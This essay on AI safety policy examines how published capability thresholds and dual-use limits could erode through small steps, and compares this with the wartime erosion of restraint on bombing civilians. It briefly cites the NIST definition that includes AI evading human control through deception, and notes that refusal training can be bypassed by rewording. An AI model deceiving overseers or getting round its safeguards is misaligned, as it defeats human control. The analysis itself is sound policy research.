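# Gradual gains in AI capability and the erosion of agreed dual-use limits

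## What an agreed limit is, and how small steps might undo it

An agreed limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a restriction that a company, a group of companies or a government states in advance so that others can check its conduct. Most such limits concern dual-use AI, which can do both good and serious harm. Since 2023, several large AI developers have published capability levels at which they would withhold a model or guard it more closely. Some have also ruled out particular uses, and governments restrict exports. Each new generation of models is somewhat more capable than the last. Some writers fear that many small gains could leave a limit formally in place but with no effect on what anyone does, as they believe happened to the limit on bombing civilians in the Second World War.

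The fear that small steps will undo an agreed limit is hard to test without careful definitions, because three different events can look alike from outside. The limit may erode gradually, its makers may change it for good reason, or someone may break it.

### Basic terms

"Dual-use" has two conflicting meanings, as *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes. In export law, the two uses are civil and military. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the European Union's official summary of its export regulation, applies the term to goods, software and technology that can serve both purposes. The EU's list includes electronics and computers, the categories that cover AI hardware. Writers on AI risk usually mean beneficial and harmful uses instead, whether or not a military is involved. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the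 example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and could help terrorists develop toxins.

A 2023 US executive order built the benefit-and-harm sense into a formal definition, and *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards institute NIST, reproduces that definition. It describes a dual-use foundation model as a large model, trained on broad data and applicable in many contexts, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Such tasks include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

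A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stated safeguards or a halt are required, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in acquiring a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues contrast this with a risk threshold, which is a ceiling on the likelihood and severity of harm, and with a compute threshold, which concerns only the amount of computation used in training. Developers mostly use capability thresholds because ability is easier to measure than risk. But ability is an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the threshold at the point where a person with the model could do severe harm much more easily than with "existing tools", a comparison that matters a good deal for the argument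 about small steps.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and the actions the developer will take if a model reaches them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the core of these documents as if-then commitments. The action is often a set of safeguards rather than a ban, so a developer may release a model that has crossed a threshold without breaking its commitment.

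Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as security against theft, filters on misuse, monitoring, restricted access and training the model to decline harmful requests. The NIST draft warns that such training is often brittle, since a model that declines a request may comply once the user rewords it. The protection offered by a limit that permits release "with safeguards" therefore depends on how well those safeguards work.

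### What limits restrict, and whom they bind

Limits can apply at different stages of a technology's life. A pledge to pause restricts development, and a rule that safeguards must be in place before customers get access restricts release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) mentions Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which restrict use. The EU regulation restricts export. A firm needs authorisation to send listed items abroad, and even unlisted items if the buyer intends them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

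Limits also differ in whom they bind. Anthropic's restrictions on use are one company's policy. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies jointly pledged to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The EU's export rules bind every exporter in the Union by law.

Company policies and laws differ most in how they can be changed. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever its leadership agrees. A law is slower to change, though the European Commission can amend the EU's list of controlled items by a simplified procedure, and the list changes periodically. In some cases the developer writes the limit, but the law governs how it must disclose a change. Zhu (2026) notes in *Silent Revision* that California now requires large developers to publish any materially modified framework, with a justification, within thirty days.

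### Erosion, revision and breach

Erosion is a limit's loss of force through a series of steps, none of which was a decision to abandon it. Revision is an open change to a limit, with reasons given. Breach is conduct that violates a limit still officially in force.

To illustrate the definitions, suppose a developer has published a rule for testing each model before release. Volunteers without scientific training plan the production of a toxin with the model's help, and experts mark the plans out of 100. If the average mark reaches 50, the developer will not release the model without stronger safeguards. The rule does not specify how long the volunteers have, and in the first year they get a full day.

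Now suppose the developer raises the mark from 50 to 60 and explains publicly that volunteers with only a search engine have begun to score 45, so a score of 50 no longer shows that the model adds much. This would be revision even if the reasons were poor, but critics could dispute them.

In another version, the figure stays at 50 and the test changes. Expert time is expensive, so the staff cut the volunteers' day to two hours. The volunteers' plans get worse, and a model that would have scored 55 under the old conditions scores 40. This is neither revision nor breach, because the developer has announced nothing and has kept to the letter of the rule. If the staff were only trying to save money, it is erosion. If a manager shortened the test so that a particular model would pass, the manager decided to abandon the limit and hid the decision. Concealed abandonment falls outside all three definitions,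 and an outsider who sees only the rule and the scores cannot tell it from erosion.

Zhu found a published change that raises the same difficulty. Google DeepMind's threshold for research and development once referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". A later version says "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which gives testers no multiple or reference period, but the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu classes such changes as announced, partly announced or silent, depending on whether a reader of the developer's own account would learn of them. Zhu deliberately leaves motive out of the classification, so it can show that a change was not fully open, but not whether it was erosion or concealment.

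Breach is the simplest case. The model scores 58, the developer releases it without stronger safeguards, and the rule remains in force. Anyone who has both the rule and the score can see the violation.

A revision or a breach is a single act, whereas erosion is the cumulative effect of a series of acts, so the categories can overlap. A breach that brings no bad consequence may make the next one easier. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that engineers had documented damage to the seals of the shuttle's boosters for years, and that each safe flight made the next one easier to approve.

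A series of honest revisions can also erode a limit. The developer might raise its mark to 60, then 70, then 90, each time openly and because the tools already available had improved. At 90 the rule might never apply to any model, though nobody had set out to abolish it. Distinguishing this from a series of sensible updates requires a reference point that does not move with the mark. Koessler and colleagues suggest one when they recommend that developers first decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which capabilities would exceed it. The limit is still effective if the mark rises because defences have improved and the risk has stayed level, but not if the risk rises with the mark. This test is weakened by the fact that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge.

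### The argument in five premises

Written out, the fear about small steps has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Someone sets a limit in advance.
2. AI capability rises in small steps.
3. Those who decide on each step judge it against the last state they accepted, and not against the original limit.
4. So they refuse no single step.
5. Accepted steps are hard to take back.

Conclusion: the limit stops binding, although nobody chose to drop it.

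Suppose the current model scores 20 on the toxin test and the limit is 50. Each new model gains 7 points, and the reviewers object only if a model gains more than 10 points on its predecessor. The next five models score 27, 34, 41, 48 and 55. The fifth is over the limit, but the reviewers never objected because no model gained more than 10 points.

In general, if the starting score is *c*, the gain per model is *s* and the limit is *L*, the limit is crossed at the first model whose number is at least (*L* − *c*)/*s*, provided that *s* is never large enough for reviewers to object. Smaller steps delay the crossing but do not prevent it. Reviewers who compared each model with 50 would have stopped the fifth one, and they would have caught the crossing at any step size, so the argument depends mostly on the premise about what reviewers compare each model with. Small steps matter because they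 are too small to alarm anyone. The result lasts because going back is difficult. Otherwise, reviewers who noticed the score of 55 could return to the model that scored 48.

### What would count as evidence

The claim that someone set the limit in advance is the easiest to check. A dated text would support it if the text is older than the model it applies to and specific enough for an outsider to apply. The timing matters because, as Koessler and colleagues observe, companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable. Vague wording would count against the claim, as would a threshold that a developer wrote only after its models had passed it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that society never settled how much AI risk to tolerate the way it did for nuclear systems, and that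 industry laboratories filled the gap with tolerances of their own. On that view, a company's threshold may be a stated limit, but society has not agreed to it, and weakening it might matter less than the absence of a public standard.

Showing that capability rises in small steps would require scores from successive models on the same test, with each gain small compared with the distance to the threshold. A single release that went from well below a threshold to well above it would be evidence against this. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *smokey this is not nam or already over the red line*, one participant argued that progress through many small improvements makes clear red lines harder to draw, and that there is a wide gap between excellent test scores and a danger grave enough to serve as one. Because of that gap, a smooth rise in scores need not mean a smooth rise in danger.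 Similarly, according to the NIST draft, tests that are easy to run may suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests fail to confirm.

The reasons developers and reviewers give for their decisions are evidence of which standard of comparison they use. Approvals based on a comparison with the previous model would support the premise, while approvals based on the original wording would count against it. Zhu describes how the standard can shift unnoticed when an auditor works only from the current text and "inherits every silent change as the new baseline". Barkett and colleagues describe another way, in which each generation of models that causes no catastrophe lowers the standard of caution for the next.

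A baseline that moves over time can be reasonable. The NIST draft covers only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already possible, because withholding a model prevents little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. This becomes a problem when that help comes from earlier models that developers released on the same reasoning. Useful evidence would therefore compare a new model with non-AI tools and, separately, with last year's models.

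A refusal, delay or withdrawal because of the limit would count against the claim that no single step is refused. A release that went ahead only after the developer had added the safeguards its framework required would also count partly against it, because the limit would have changed what the developer did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a threshold crossed. Whether such an announcement supports the claim depends on what the developer did next. An unbroken run of approvals, with no added safeguards and with scores beyond the original limit, would strongly support it.

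Some steps are harder to take back than others. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, it cannot collect the copies. Access through a company's own servers is technically easy to switch off, so evidence that this step is hard to reverse would have to show that customers, contracts or rivals make withdrawal difficult. Successful withdrawals would count against the premise that steps are hard to take back, and so would commitments that grew stronger from one version of a framework to the next. Zhu also found some such commitments.

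The conclusion needs separate evidence because it includes a claim about what people decided. An open decision to drop a limit would refute it for that limit, even if small steps had led to the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites the third version of Anthropic's policy, which removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, as an explained change. Without an explanation, outsiders can hardly tell adaptation from weakening. Barkett and colleagues admit that the public record fits both normalization and honest learning. As a partial test, they propose looking at what each change followed, with new safety findings suggesting learning and competitors' moves suggesting normalization. The test will be hardest to apply around a major release, when new findings and competitive pressure tend to arrive together.

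## How the limit on bombing civilians gave way between 1939 and 1945

The Second World War began with public promises to spare civilians from air attack and ended with the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Orders, diplomatic notes and memoirs survive from almost every stage in between, so historians can find out who changed this limit, when, and what they thought they were doing, which outsiders can rarely do for a company's safety policy.

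### What governments promised in 1939

In 1899, before aeroplanes existed, delegates at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but too few states ratified its renewal in 1907. Jurists from six countries drafted a fuller code in the winter of 1922–23. The air warfare part of the Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923) forbade bombing to terrorise civilians. It allowed attacks only on military forces, works and depots, important arms factories, and transport lines that served the military. Away from the ground fighting, crews could not attack even these targets if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. That rule would have prohibited most British bombing of Germany after 1941, but governments never adopted the code.

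On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt (1939) asked Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland to declare that their forces would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilians or unfortified cities from the air. Each government's pledge would depend on its opponents observing the same rules.

The British, French and German governments all agreed to Roosevelt's appeal, on the condition that the other side show the same restraint. The British Embassy in Washington (1939) told Roosevelt that such restraint was "already the settled policy" of its government. France agreed to bomb only strictly military objectives but reserved the right to respond as it saw fit if the enemy did not, in a reply that the American ambassador Bullitt (1939) cabled home the same day. Hitler endorsed the appeal "unconditionally" but two sentences later made German restraint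 depend on the other side's (Hansard, *War and civilians german declarations*, 1939).

German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times on 1 September, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1943). The minister dated Hitler's reply to 3 September, but in it Hitler refers to "my Reichstag speech of to-day", which he gave on the 1st. On 13 September Hitler's headquarters announced that German forces would bomb and shell open towns in Poland. The American chargé d'affaires in Berlin, Kirk (1939), told Washington that Germany officially justified this by saying Polish authorities had been calling on townspeople to fight. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) took the announcement as Germany's real answer to Roosevelt.

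Within a fortnight, the condition on the British promise had arguably failed, yet the Royal Air Force (RAF) went on dropping leaflets over Germany. Eight months before the first British raid on the Ruhr, Lord Mottistone asked in the House of Lords whether the government still stood by its declaration, which had confined British forces to "strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word". He passed on another peer's warning that once Britain bombed a little factory in a little town, it would be on a slippery slope to a larger town, then a city, and finally the destruction of both sides' capitals (Hansard, 1939).

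Lord Strabolgi, speaking for Labour, replied that he could think of only one target in Germany, the fortified island of Heligoland, that bombers could attack without endangering civilians. He wanted British commanders to have a free hand if Germany waged illegal air war. The Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, said that modern war drew a nation's whole industry into the fighting, which made it much harder to tell combatants from non-combatants. Under confidential instructions in the papers of the British Embassy in Washington, troops billeted in a town were certainly a military objective, but bombing them might endanger civilians out of all proportion, so commanders had to decide "in the spirit of these instructions".

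The declaration was made publicly, before the bombing it was meant to govern, so it meets the first premise of the small-steps argument. But it depended on the conduct of an enemy who had already broken his word, and an outsider could not have used it to judge whether a raid on a factory surrounded by houses was allowed.

### From leaflets to firestorms

On 14 May 1940, four days after Germany attacked the Netherlands, Belgium and France, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam. They killed roughly 850 to 900 people, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000. The next day the British War Cabinet authorised attacks east of the Rhine, and about 100 bombers set out that night for oil plants and railways in the Ruhr. The crews still had orders to aim at military and industrial targets, but the government had accepted that the raids would kill people who lived nearby.

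On the night of 24 August 1940, German aircraft dropped bombs on central London, probably through a navigation error. The RAF bombed Berlin the following night and returned several times in the next two weeks. Hitler promised in a speech on 4 September to wipe out British cities, and the mass raids on London began three days later. In December, after a German attack had burned the centre of Coventry, the War Cabinet approved a raid targeting the centre of Mannheim. In July 1941, a directive to Bomber Command, the RAF's long-range bombing force, named civilian morale as one of two main objectives, alongside the railways.

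The following month a civil servant, D. M. Butt, compared about 650 photographs taken from bombers in June and July with the crews' reports. Of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target, one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, where industrial haze hid the ground, the figure was one in ten. A circle with a five-mile radius covers nearly 80 square miles, so a crew that came within that distance could still have bombed open fields.

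After Butt's report, the government chose to aim at targets its crews could find rather than give up night bombing or wait for better navigation equipment. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of enemy civilians, especially industrial workers. The next day the head of the RAF, Charles Portal, wrote to make clear that the aiming points were built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. According to the Oxford Philosophical Society, Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, argued for bombing working-class districts because middle-class houses stood too far apart and would waste bombs.

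In late July 1943 British raids on Hamburg started a firestorm, a fire so large that it draws in gale-force winds. Most estimates of the dead lie between 34,000 and 43,000. For Dresden, bombed in February 1945, the physicist Freeman Dyson gave a range of 25,000 to 60,000 in a 2006 essay, excerpted in y2karl's *I am become Freeman Dyson, the destroyer of worlds*. A commission of historians appointed by the city has since put the toll at no more than 25,000. On the night of 9 March 1945 American bombers burned the most crowded districts of Tokyo. MercatorNet's *Among the dead cities* gives 85,000 deaths, while *‘The most humane of all weapons’* (Goddard and Larkin, 2023) gives more than 100,000. Estimates for Hiroshima run from about 70,000 to 140,000 by the end of 1945. Totals for a whole country vary even more. Goddard and Larkin put deaths from strategic bombing in Germany above 600,000,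 but the historian Richard Overy's more recent count is about 350,000.

These numbers are a poor guide to when the limit changed. Dyson recalled in the same essay that Bomber Command tried to start a firestorm every time it attacked a city, but succeeded only at Hamburg and Dresden and never learned why. Deaths therefore jumped at Hamburg because a firestorm took hold, not because Bomber Command had new permission. It had been following the same policy for seventeen months.

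American policy in Japan changed more abruptly. High-altitude attacks on aircraft factories had produced poor results, so General Curtis LeMay sent his bombers over Tokyo low and at night, loaded with incendiaries. Goddard and Larkin maintain that American officers still thought of their service as a precision force. They argue that the interwar air force had come to judge its duty to spare civilians by whether it followed a precision doctrine rather than by whether civilians died, a test it could pass while burning cities.

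### How the change looked from inside

Dyson is the most quoted witness to a gradual change. He joined Bomber Command's research section on 25 July 1943, aged 19 (*A Failure of Intelligence*, 2006). The blog post *Sunday Sermon* (Mike the Mad Biologist, 2007) reproduces a passage from Dyson's memoir, *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), that lists the positions he gave up. He began the war as a follower of Gandhi, opposed to all violence. After a year he decided that nonviolence would not work against Hitler, but he still opposed bombing. A couple of years later he accepted bombing as necessary but opposed the indiscriminate bombing of cities. Once at Bomber Command, he found that it was bombing cities indiscriminately and told himself that this was helping to win the war. When he came to doubt that too, he told himself that he was at least saving the lives of the crews, but by the spring of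 1945 he could no longer find an excuse.

Dyson's list is an excellent description of how a decent person can come to accept something he would once have refused. It is weaker evidence about how the limit itself gave way. Dyson arrived seventeen months after the February 1942 directive, so he was adjusting in small steps to a policy others had already settled. He also wrote the list more than thirty years later, and memory may have made the steps neater than they were. Still, governments need staff to carry out a policy, and his account helps explain why so few of them objected.

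Dyson's recollection of August 1945 bears more directly on the premise that people judge each step against the last state they accepted. Bomber Command expected to move to Okinawa and join the war against Japan. In the oral history *Hiroshima and the end of Bomber Command*, Dyson says that Bomber Command would have killed more people in Japan within a couple of months than died at Hiroshima, so his colleagues saw the atomic bomb as "pure gain". They were comparing Hiroshima with the conventional bombing they were about to do, and it would have looked very different if they had compared it with the declaration of 1939.

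Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that American leaders did not agonise over using the atomic bomb because they had been deliberately burning Japanese cities for five months. The nuclear history blog Restricted Data asks whether the United States crossed a line at Hiroshima. The attack looks especially grave on its own, but less of a departure in the context of its time. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe would not have accepted that context as an excuse. In a passage quoted by History News Network, she wrote that Hiroshima was no borderline case, since those responsible had chosen to kill the innocent as a means to an end. She added that even the area bombing of German cities had left people some chance to reach shelter.

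Jonathan Glover, another philosopher, traces the slide back further in *Humanity* (1999), to the British naval blockade of the First World War, which starved German civilians. He argues that accepting the blockade made it easier for people to accept area bombing, which in turn prepared them for Hiroshima. Glover also describes a different process, which the bookseller World of Books calls fragmented responsibility in its summary of the book. The scientists thought they were only supplying a weapon, the crews were obeying orders, and no politician was clearly in charge. Fragmentation divides one decision among many people, so it can produce a terrible result in a single step, whereas a slide takes years and one person could make every decision in it. Evidence that nobody felt responsible for Hiroshima therefore does not by itself show that the limit wore away gradually.

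### Rival explanations

Overy's *The Bombing War* (2013) attributes the British campaign to deliberate choices made early on. In his account, the War Cabinet acted in May 1940 because the battle in France was going badly and because Churchill, prime minister for five days, was more willing to bomb than his predecessor, and much less because of Rotterdam. If Overy is right, the archives should contain orders that clearly broke with earlier policy, written by people who knew they were changing it. Portal's note of 15 February 1942 is such a document, and under the small-steps account nobody would have needed to write it.

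Britain had abandoned its limit and hidden the decision. The note shows no sign of drift, so the change does not fit the definition of erosion. The directive was not an open revision either, because the air minister, Archibald Sinclair, kept assuring Parliament that Bomber Command attacked military objectives. But the earlier steps may have made the decision easier, since the July 1941 directive had already named morale as an objective and officers had spent seven months attacking it.

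Leaders at the time explained the escalation as retaliation, which the reservations of 1939 had allowed for. If they were right, each escalation should follow an enemy attack, and each side should hold back as long as its enemy does. The raids on Berlin in August 1940 and on Mannheim fit this well. But Britain held back from September 1939 to May 1940, even though Germany had bombed Polish towns. The directive of February 1942 fits even worse, because the heavy raids on Britain had ended nine months earlier.

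Poor accuracy may explain why the policy began, and it would help explain the timing of that directive. Bomber Command could not hit factories, so it aimed at the cities around them. If that was the reason, the old limit should have returned as accuracy improved. By late 1944 new radio aids and specialist target-marking crews let British bombers find much smaller targets, but Bomber Command still directed a large share of its effort at city areas. The policy's persistence looks more like an example of the fifth premise, that accepted steps are hard to take back. Churchill did try to reverse course in March 1945, after Dresden, when he wrote to his chiefs of staff that the time had come to review the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror". They objected to the wording, and he replaced it with a milder version.

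*To Bomb or Not To Bomb* (Baker, 2023) summarises the work of another political scientist, Alexander Downes, who attributes attacks on civilians to desperation to win and limit one's own losses, or to a desire for territory. If desperation is the cause, limits should give way when a war goes badly or threatens to bring very heavy losses, whether the step past the limit is small or large. May 1940 fits that prediction, as does the spring of 1945, when American commanders hoped to defeat Japan without an invasion.

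Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) looks at the organisational culture of armed forces. Since the 1920s the RAF had justified its independence from the army and navy by the promise of long-range bombing, while the German air force planned mainly to support ground troops. If culture shapes restraint, two services should respond differently to the same provocation, and a force should show more restraint with weapons it never wanted. Poison gas is a test of the second prediction. The Anglo-French declaration of 1939 covered gas as well as bombing, with the same reservation, and Germany gave a matching assurance. Neither side dropped gas on the other's cities in nearly six years of war.

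Legro argues that gas went unused because neither military had built its plans around it. On the small-steps account, the reason is that any use of gas is plainly different from none, whereas bombers can aim a little closer to houses each month. Fear of retaliation could also explain the restraint, because both sides held large stocks of gas. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that at least one limit governments had set survived the pressures of total war.

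All these accounts assume that a limit existed in the first place. Goddard and Larkin found that airmen and their critics had argued fiercely between the wars about whether sparing civilians was the right standard. Some officers thought it more humane to threaten cities, because the threat might deter a war or end one quickly. European powers had meanwhile bombed colonial populations with few qualms. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* (2025), add that the law in force before 1949 prohibited useless violence against civilians but largely permitted violence that helped to win. If the norm was this weak, the first serious pressure should have been enough to overcome it, without a long series of steps. Britain's eight months of restraint are some evidence against this, though restraint also gave the government time it wanted to build up its bomber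 force.

These comparisons support a narrower version of the small-steps account than its proponents usually defend. The account explains the attitudes of people like Dyson and why Hiroshima followed Tokyo so easily, but not the two British decisions that mattered most, in May 1940 and February 1942. Ministers and officers made those decisions knowingly and for reasons they could state.

### The norm after 1945

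Governments rebuilt the limit on bombing civilians in a stronger form after the war, which shows that accepted steps can be taken back. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols prohibited deliberate attacks on civilians even where useful, which Hathaway and colleagues describe as a first in the law of war. Additional Protocol I, of 1977, defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Every other object is civilian, with no category in between. An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

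That definition came thirty-two years after Hiroshima, and it took the public reaction to the Vietnam War to bring it about. The United States signed the protocol but has not ratified it, although it accepts some of the rules as customary law. Even so, the limit's recovery counts against any claim that a lost limit is lost for good. In a thesis that follows the norm from 1899 to the drone era, Baker concludes that it grew stronger when others enforced it and that the dominant power of the day often weakened it.

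Hathaway and colleagues believe that the rebuilt line has since begun to blur, and their account fits the small-steps argument better than the history of 1939–45 does. In 1980 a US Air Force handbook declared it permissible to attack economic targets that supported enemy operations only indirectly. In 1990 W. Hays Parks, a legal adviser to the US Army, published a guide that treated objects in "dual use" by civilians and the military as lawful targets. During the Gulf War the following year, American aircraft bombed Iraqi power facilities and bridges. In the 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO gradually widened its list of targets. When some allies resisted, the United States set up a separate approval process, in which the commanding general could authorise a strike expected to kill fewer than twenty civilians.

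After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the category of military objectives expanded to include objects that merely sustain a war. By 2016 American aircraft were bombing the Islamic State group's banks, cash stores, oil wells and tanker trucks. French, British and Russian officials defended their own strikes on the group's oil in similar terms. The United States and Israel also treat a whole building as a military objective if any part of it is one. Under this view, when fighters store weapons in one of a building's thirty apartments, an attacker need not count the destruction of the other twenty-nine as civilian damage, though any residents killed still count. Hathaway and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect", in which lawyers and commanders treat each expansion as a precedent for the next war.

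Parts of this record do not look like erosion. The handbooks were official publications, which makes them closer to open revision than to drift, and many of the objects now labelled dual-use were lawful targets long before anyone used the term. Some steps have also met resistance. Several NATO members refused to attack poppy production in Afghanistan, and in 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. Hathaway and colleagues themselves deny that the wider reading has become customary law, because only a few states have endorsed it. But they describe the same mechanism as the third premise. Each new interpretation was compared with practice in the previous war, and the interpretations moved further from the 1977 text.

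### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it strains

The value of comparing AI with the bombing case depends on what the two have in common, and one shared feature is vague wording. The meaning of "military objective" widened from barracks to factories and then to the people who worked in them. An AI rule could be reinterpreted in a similar way if it sets a capability threshold at "substantial" help to a novice or requires "adequate" safeguards.

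Britain reserved the right to drop its restraint on bombing civilians if Germany did not reciprocate. An AI developer makes the same kind of conditional promise when its commitment lapses if a rival ignores the same danger. Such a clause may be reasonable, since restraint by one party may protect nobody, but it means the limit holds only until one competitor ignores the danger.

The Butt Report also suggests a parallel with AI safeguards. British commanders had to choose between bombing whole districts and hardly bombing at all, because their crews could not hit a factory without hitting the houses around it. AI developers face a similar problem when their safeguards cannot reliably tell a vaccine researcher from someone who wants to make a weapon. Withholding the capability from both holds back legitimate research, which creates pressure to release it to both. Better safeguards would relieve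 that pressure only if developers used them to restore the original limit. Bomber Command did not restore its own limit when its accuracy improved.

The two cases differ, however, in the role of rising capability. The small-steps argument about AI begins with models that keep getting better, whereas the limit on bombing gave way in 1941 because aircraft performed far worse than their commanders had believed. Larger fleets and better incendiaries made the later destruction possible, but the history is an imperfect example of steady technical progress eroding a limit.

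War and commerce also differ in the risks of restraint and in who can enforce it. The British government in May 1940 feared invasion, while an AI company that holds back a model may lose customers, investors or staff, which should make commercial limits easier to keep. Governments can also impose the same rule on all companies within a country, whereas no authority could impose one on both Britain and Germany. However, the end of the war in 1945 gave governments a chance to reflect on the deaths and write new law, and commercial competition has no scheduled point at which to do the same.

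The comparison between bombing and AI is weakest on intent. From February 1942 British bombers deliberately attacked residential areas, whereas a developer who releases a model above its threshold does not intend anyone to make a toxin, and perhaps nobody will. Some revisions to AI limits are therefore easier to defend, because new evidence can show that a danger was smaller than people feared, while no discovery about Hamburg could have made its residents a military objective. But harm from AI may also be harder to notice. Bomber crews knew when they had hit people's homes, and reconnaissance photographs showed the RAF the damage by the next clear day. A company could cross its own limit several times before any harm appeared, and conclude from the absence of harm that the limit had been too strict.

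The American air force's shift from limiting outcomes to following procedure is the part of this history that applies most directly to AI. A developer can promise to keep a danger below some level, or it can promise to run certain tests and write a report before each release. The procedural promise is easier to keep and to audit. But a company could keep it for years while the danger it was meant to contain kept rising, just as American officers could follow a precision doctrine while their bombs burned cities.

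## Why a series of small steps can be accepted when one large step would not

Freeman Dyson's colleagues at Bomber Command saw the atomic bomb as an improvement because they compared it with the raids they were about to fly. The third premise of the small-steps argument is that reviewers likewise usually compare each step with the last state they accepted, rather than with the original limit. The fourth premise is that they therefore accept every step.

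### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

Suppose a reviewer refuses any rise of more than 10 per cent over the last level she accepted. A company asks for twenty rises in a row, each of 9 per cent, and she approves them all because each is under her limit. A level that starts at 100 goes to 109, then to 118.8, and reaches about 560 after the twentieth approval. In general, *n* rises at a rate *g* multiply the starting level by (1 + *g*)ⁿ.

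A colleague applies the same 10 per cent tolerance but measures from the original level. He accepts 109 and refuses 118.8, so he stops the series at the second step. Both reviewers would have refused a single jump from 100 to 560.

The first reviewer also allows larger absolute rises over time, although her rule stays the same. She would have refused a rise of 11 points at the start, but the twentieth rise is 46 points. Using an older baseline would help, but small enough steps will get past any baseline that moves with them. If she compared each request with the level before the most recent approval, she would see a rise of 18.8 per cent and refuse. A company that asked for 4 per cent at a time would still get through, because two such rises come to 8.2 per cent.

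Reviewers might accept a series of small steps for several reasons. They may be unable to say which step crosses the line, or they may not know where the series began. They may assume that because earlier steps were safe, the next one is permitted. Or they may face someone who deliberately keeps each step too small to be worth contesting. A remedy for one of these problems can be useless for another.

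### Vague boundaries

Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away never turns a heap into something else. So 9,999 grains make a heap, and so do 9,998. Anyone who keeps going must conclude that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about where the reasoning in this paradox fails.

A rule against giving novices "substantial" help with a weapon is vague in the same way as the word "heap". A reviewer may remember the rule perfectly and compare every model with it, yet never be able to say that the last model was acceptable and this one is not. But vague words still have clear cases at both ends. Three grains are plainly not a heap, and a model that talks a beginner through every stage of making a toxin is plainly giving substantial help. So vagueness can explain why a reviewer is late to reject a model, but not why she would never reject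 one.

Accepting a borderline case may also move the boundary. *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) tested this on psychology students with an imaginary dispute in Finland over which areas deserved protection for their natural beauty. An area qualified if it had an "unusually high" number of large animal species. The students read that areas with 224 and 259 species had qualified and that areas with 114 and 149 had not. They also read that one more area had qualified, which had 194 species for some students and 218 for others. They then decided whether a new area with 179 species qualified.

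Of the 15 students who had seen the ruling on an extra area with 194 species, 11 protected the new area, compared with none of the 15 who had seen the ruling on one with 218. A likely reason is that the new area's species count is closer to 194 than to the rejected area's 149, but closer to 149 than to 218. Another 30 students rated an argument that protecting the extra area would lead to protecting the new one. They found it more convincing when the extra area had 194 species (an average rating of 4) than when it had 218 (2.6).

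The effect is large for such a small experiment, though it covers only one step. The students were also behaving sensibly, because the earlier rulings were their only guide to what "unusually high" meant. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) later reported three experiments that support the same conclusion. People found a slippery-slope argument stronger when the start and end of the slope were more alike, and so more likely to seem to belong to one category. This is better evidence for short slides than for long ones. Because the start and end of a long slide are very different, it can happen this way only if each accepted case becomes the precedent for the next.

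### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stock levels at the start of their careers as normal and measures decline from there. Stocks can then fall for a century without any one scientist recording more than a moderate loss, and the original level can be forgotten.

A series of small steps can be accepted because reviewers change and the new ones don't see the earlier figures. This can happen even when the limit is precise and every reviewer is conscientious. A new auditor, for example, may know only a company's current policy. The company can fix this fairly easily by keeping the old figures and requiring reviewers to use them. But old figures won't help a reviewer who has the original wording and can't tell what it covers.

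### Normalization of deviance and the *Challenger* launches

The engineers who worked on the space shuttle's boosters kept good records and mostly stayed in their jobs, so forgetting does not explain what they did. Each booster arrived at the launch site in segments, and two rubber O-rings at every joint were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. The designers assumed the gas would never damage the rings, so the original limit on damage was zero.

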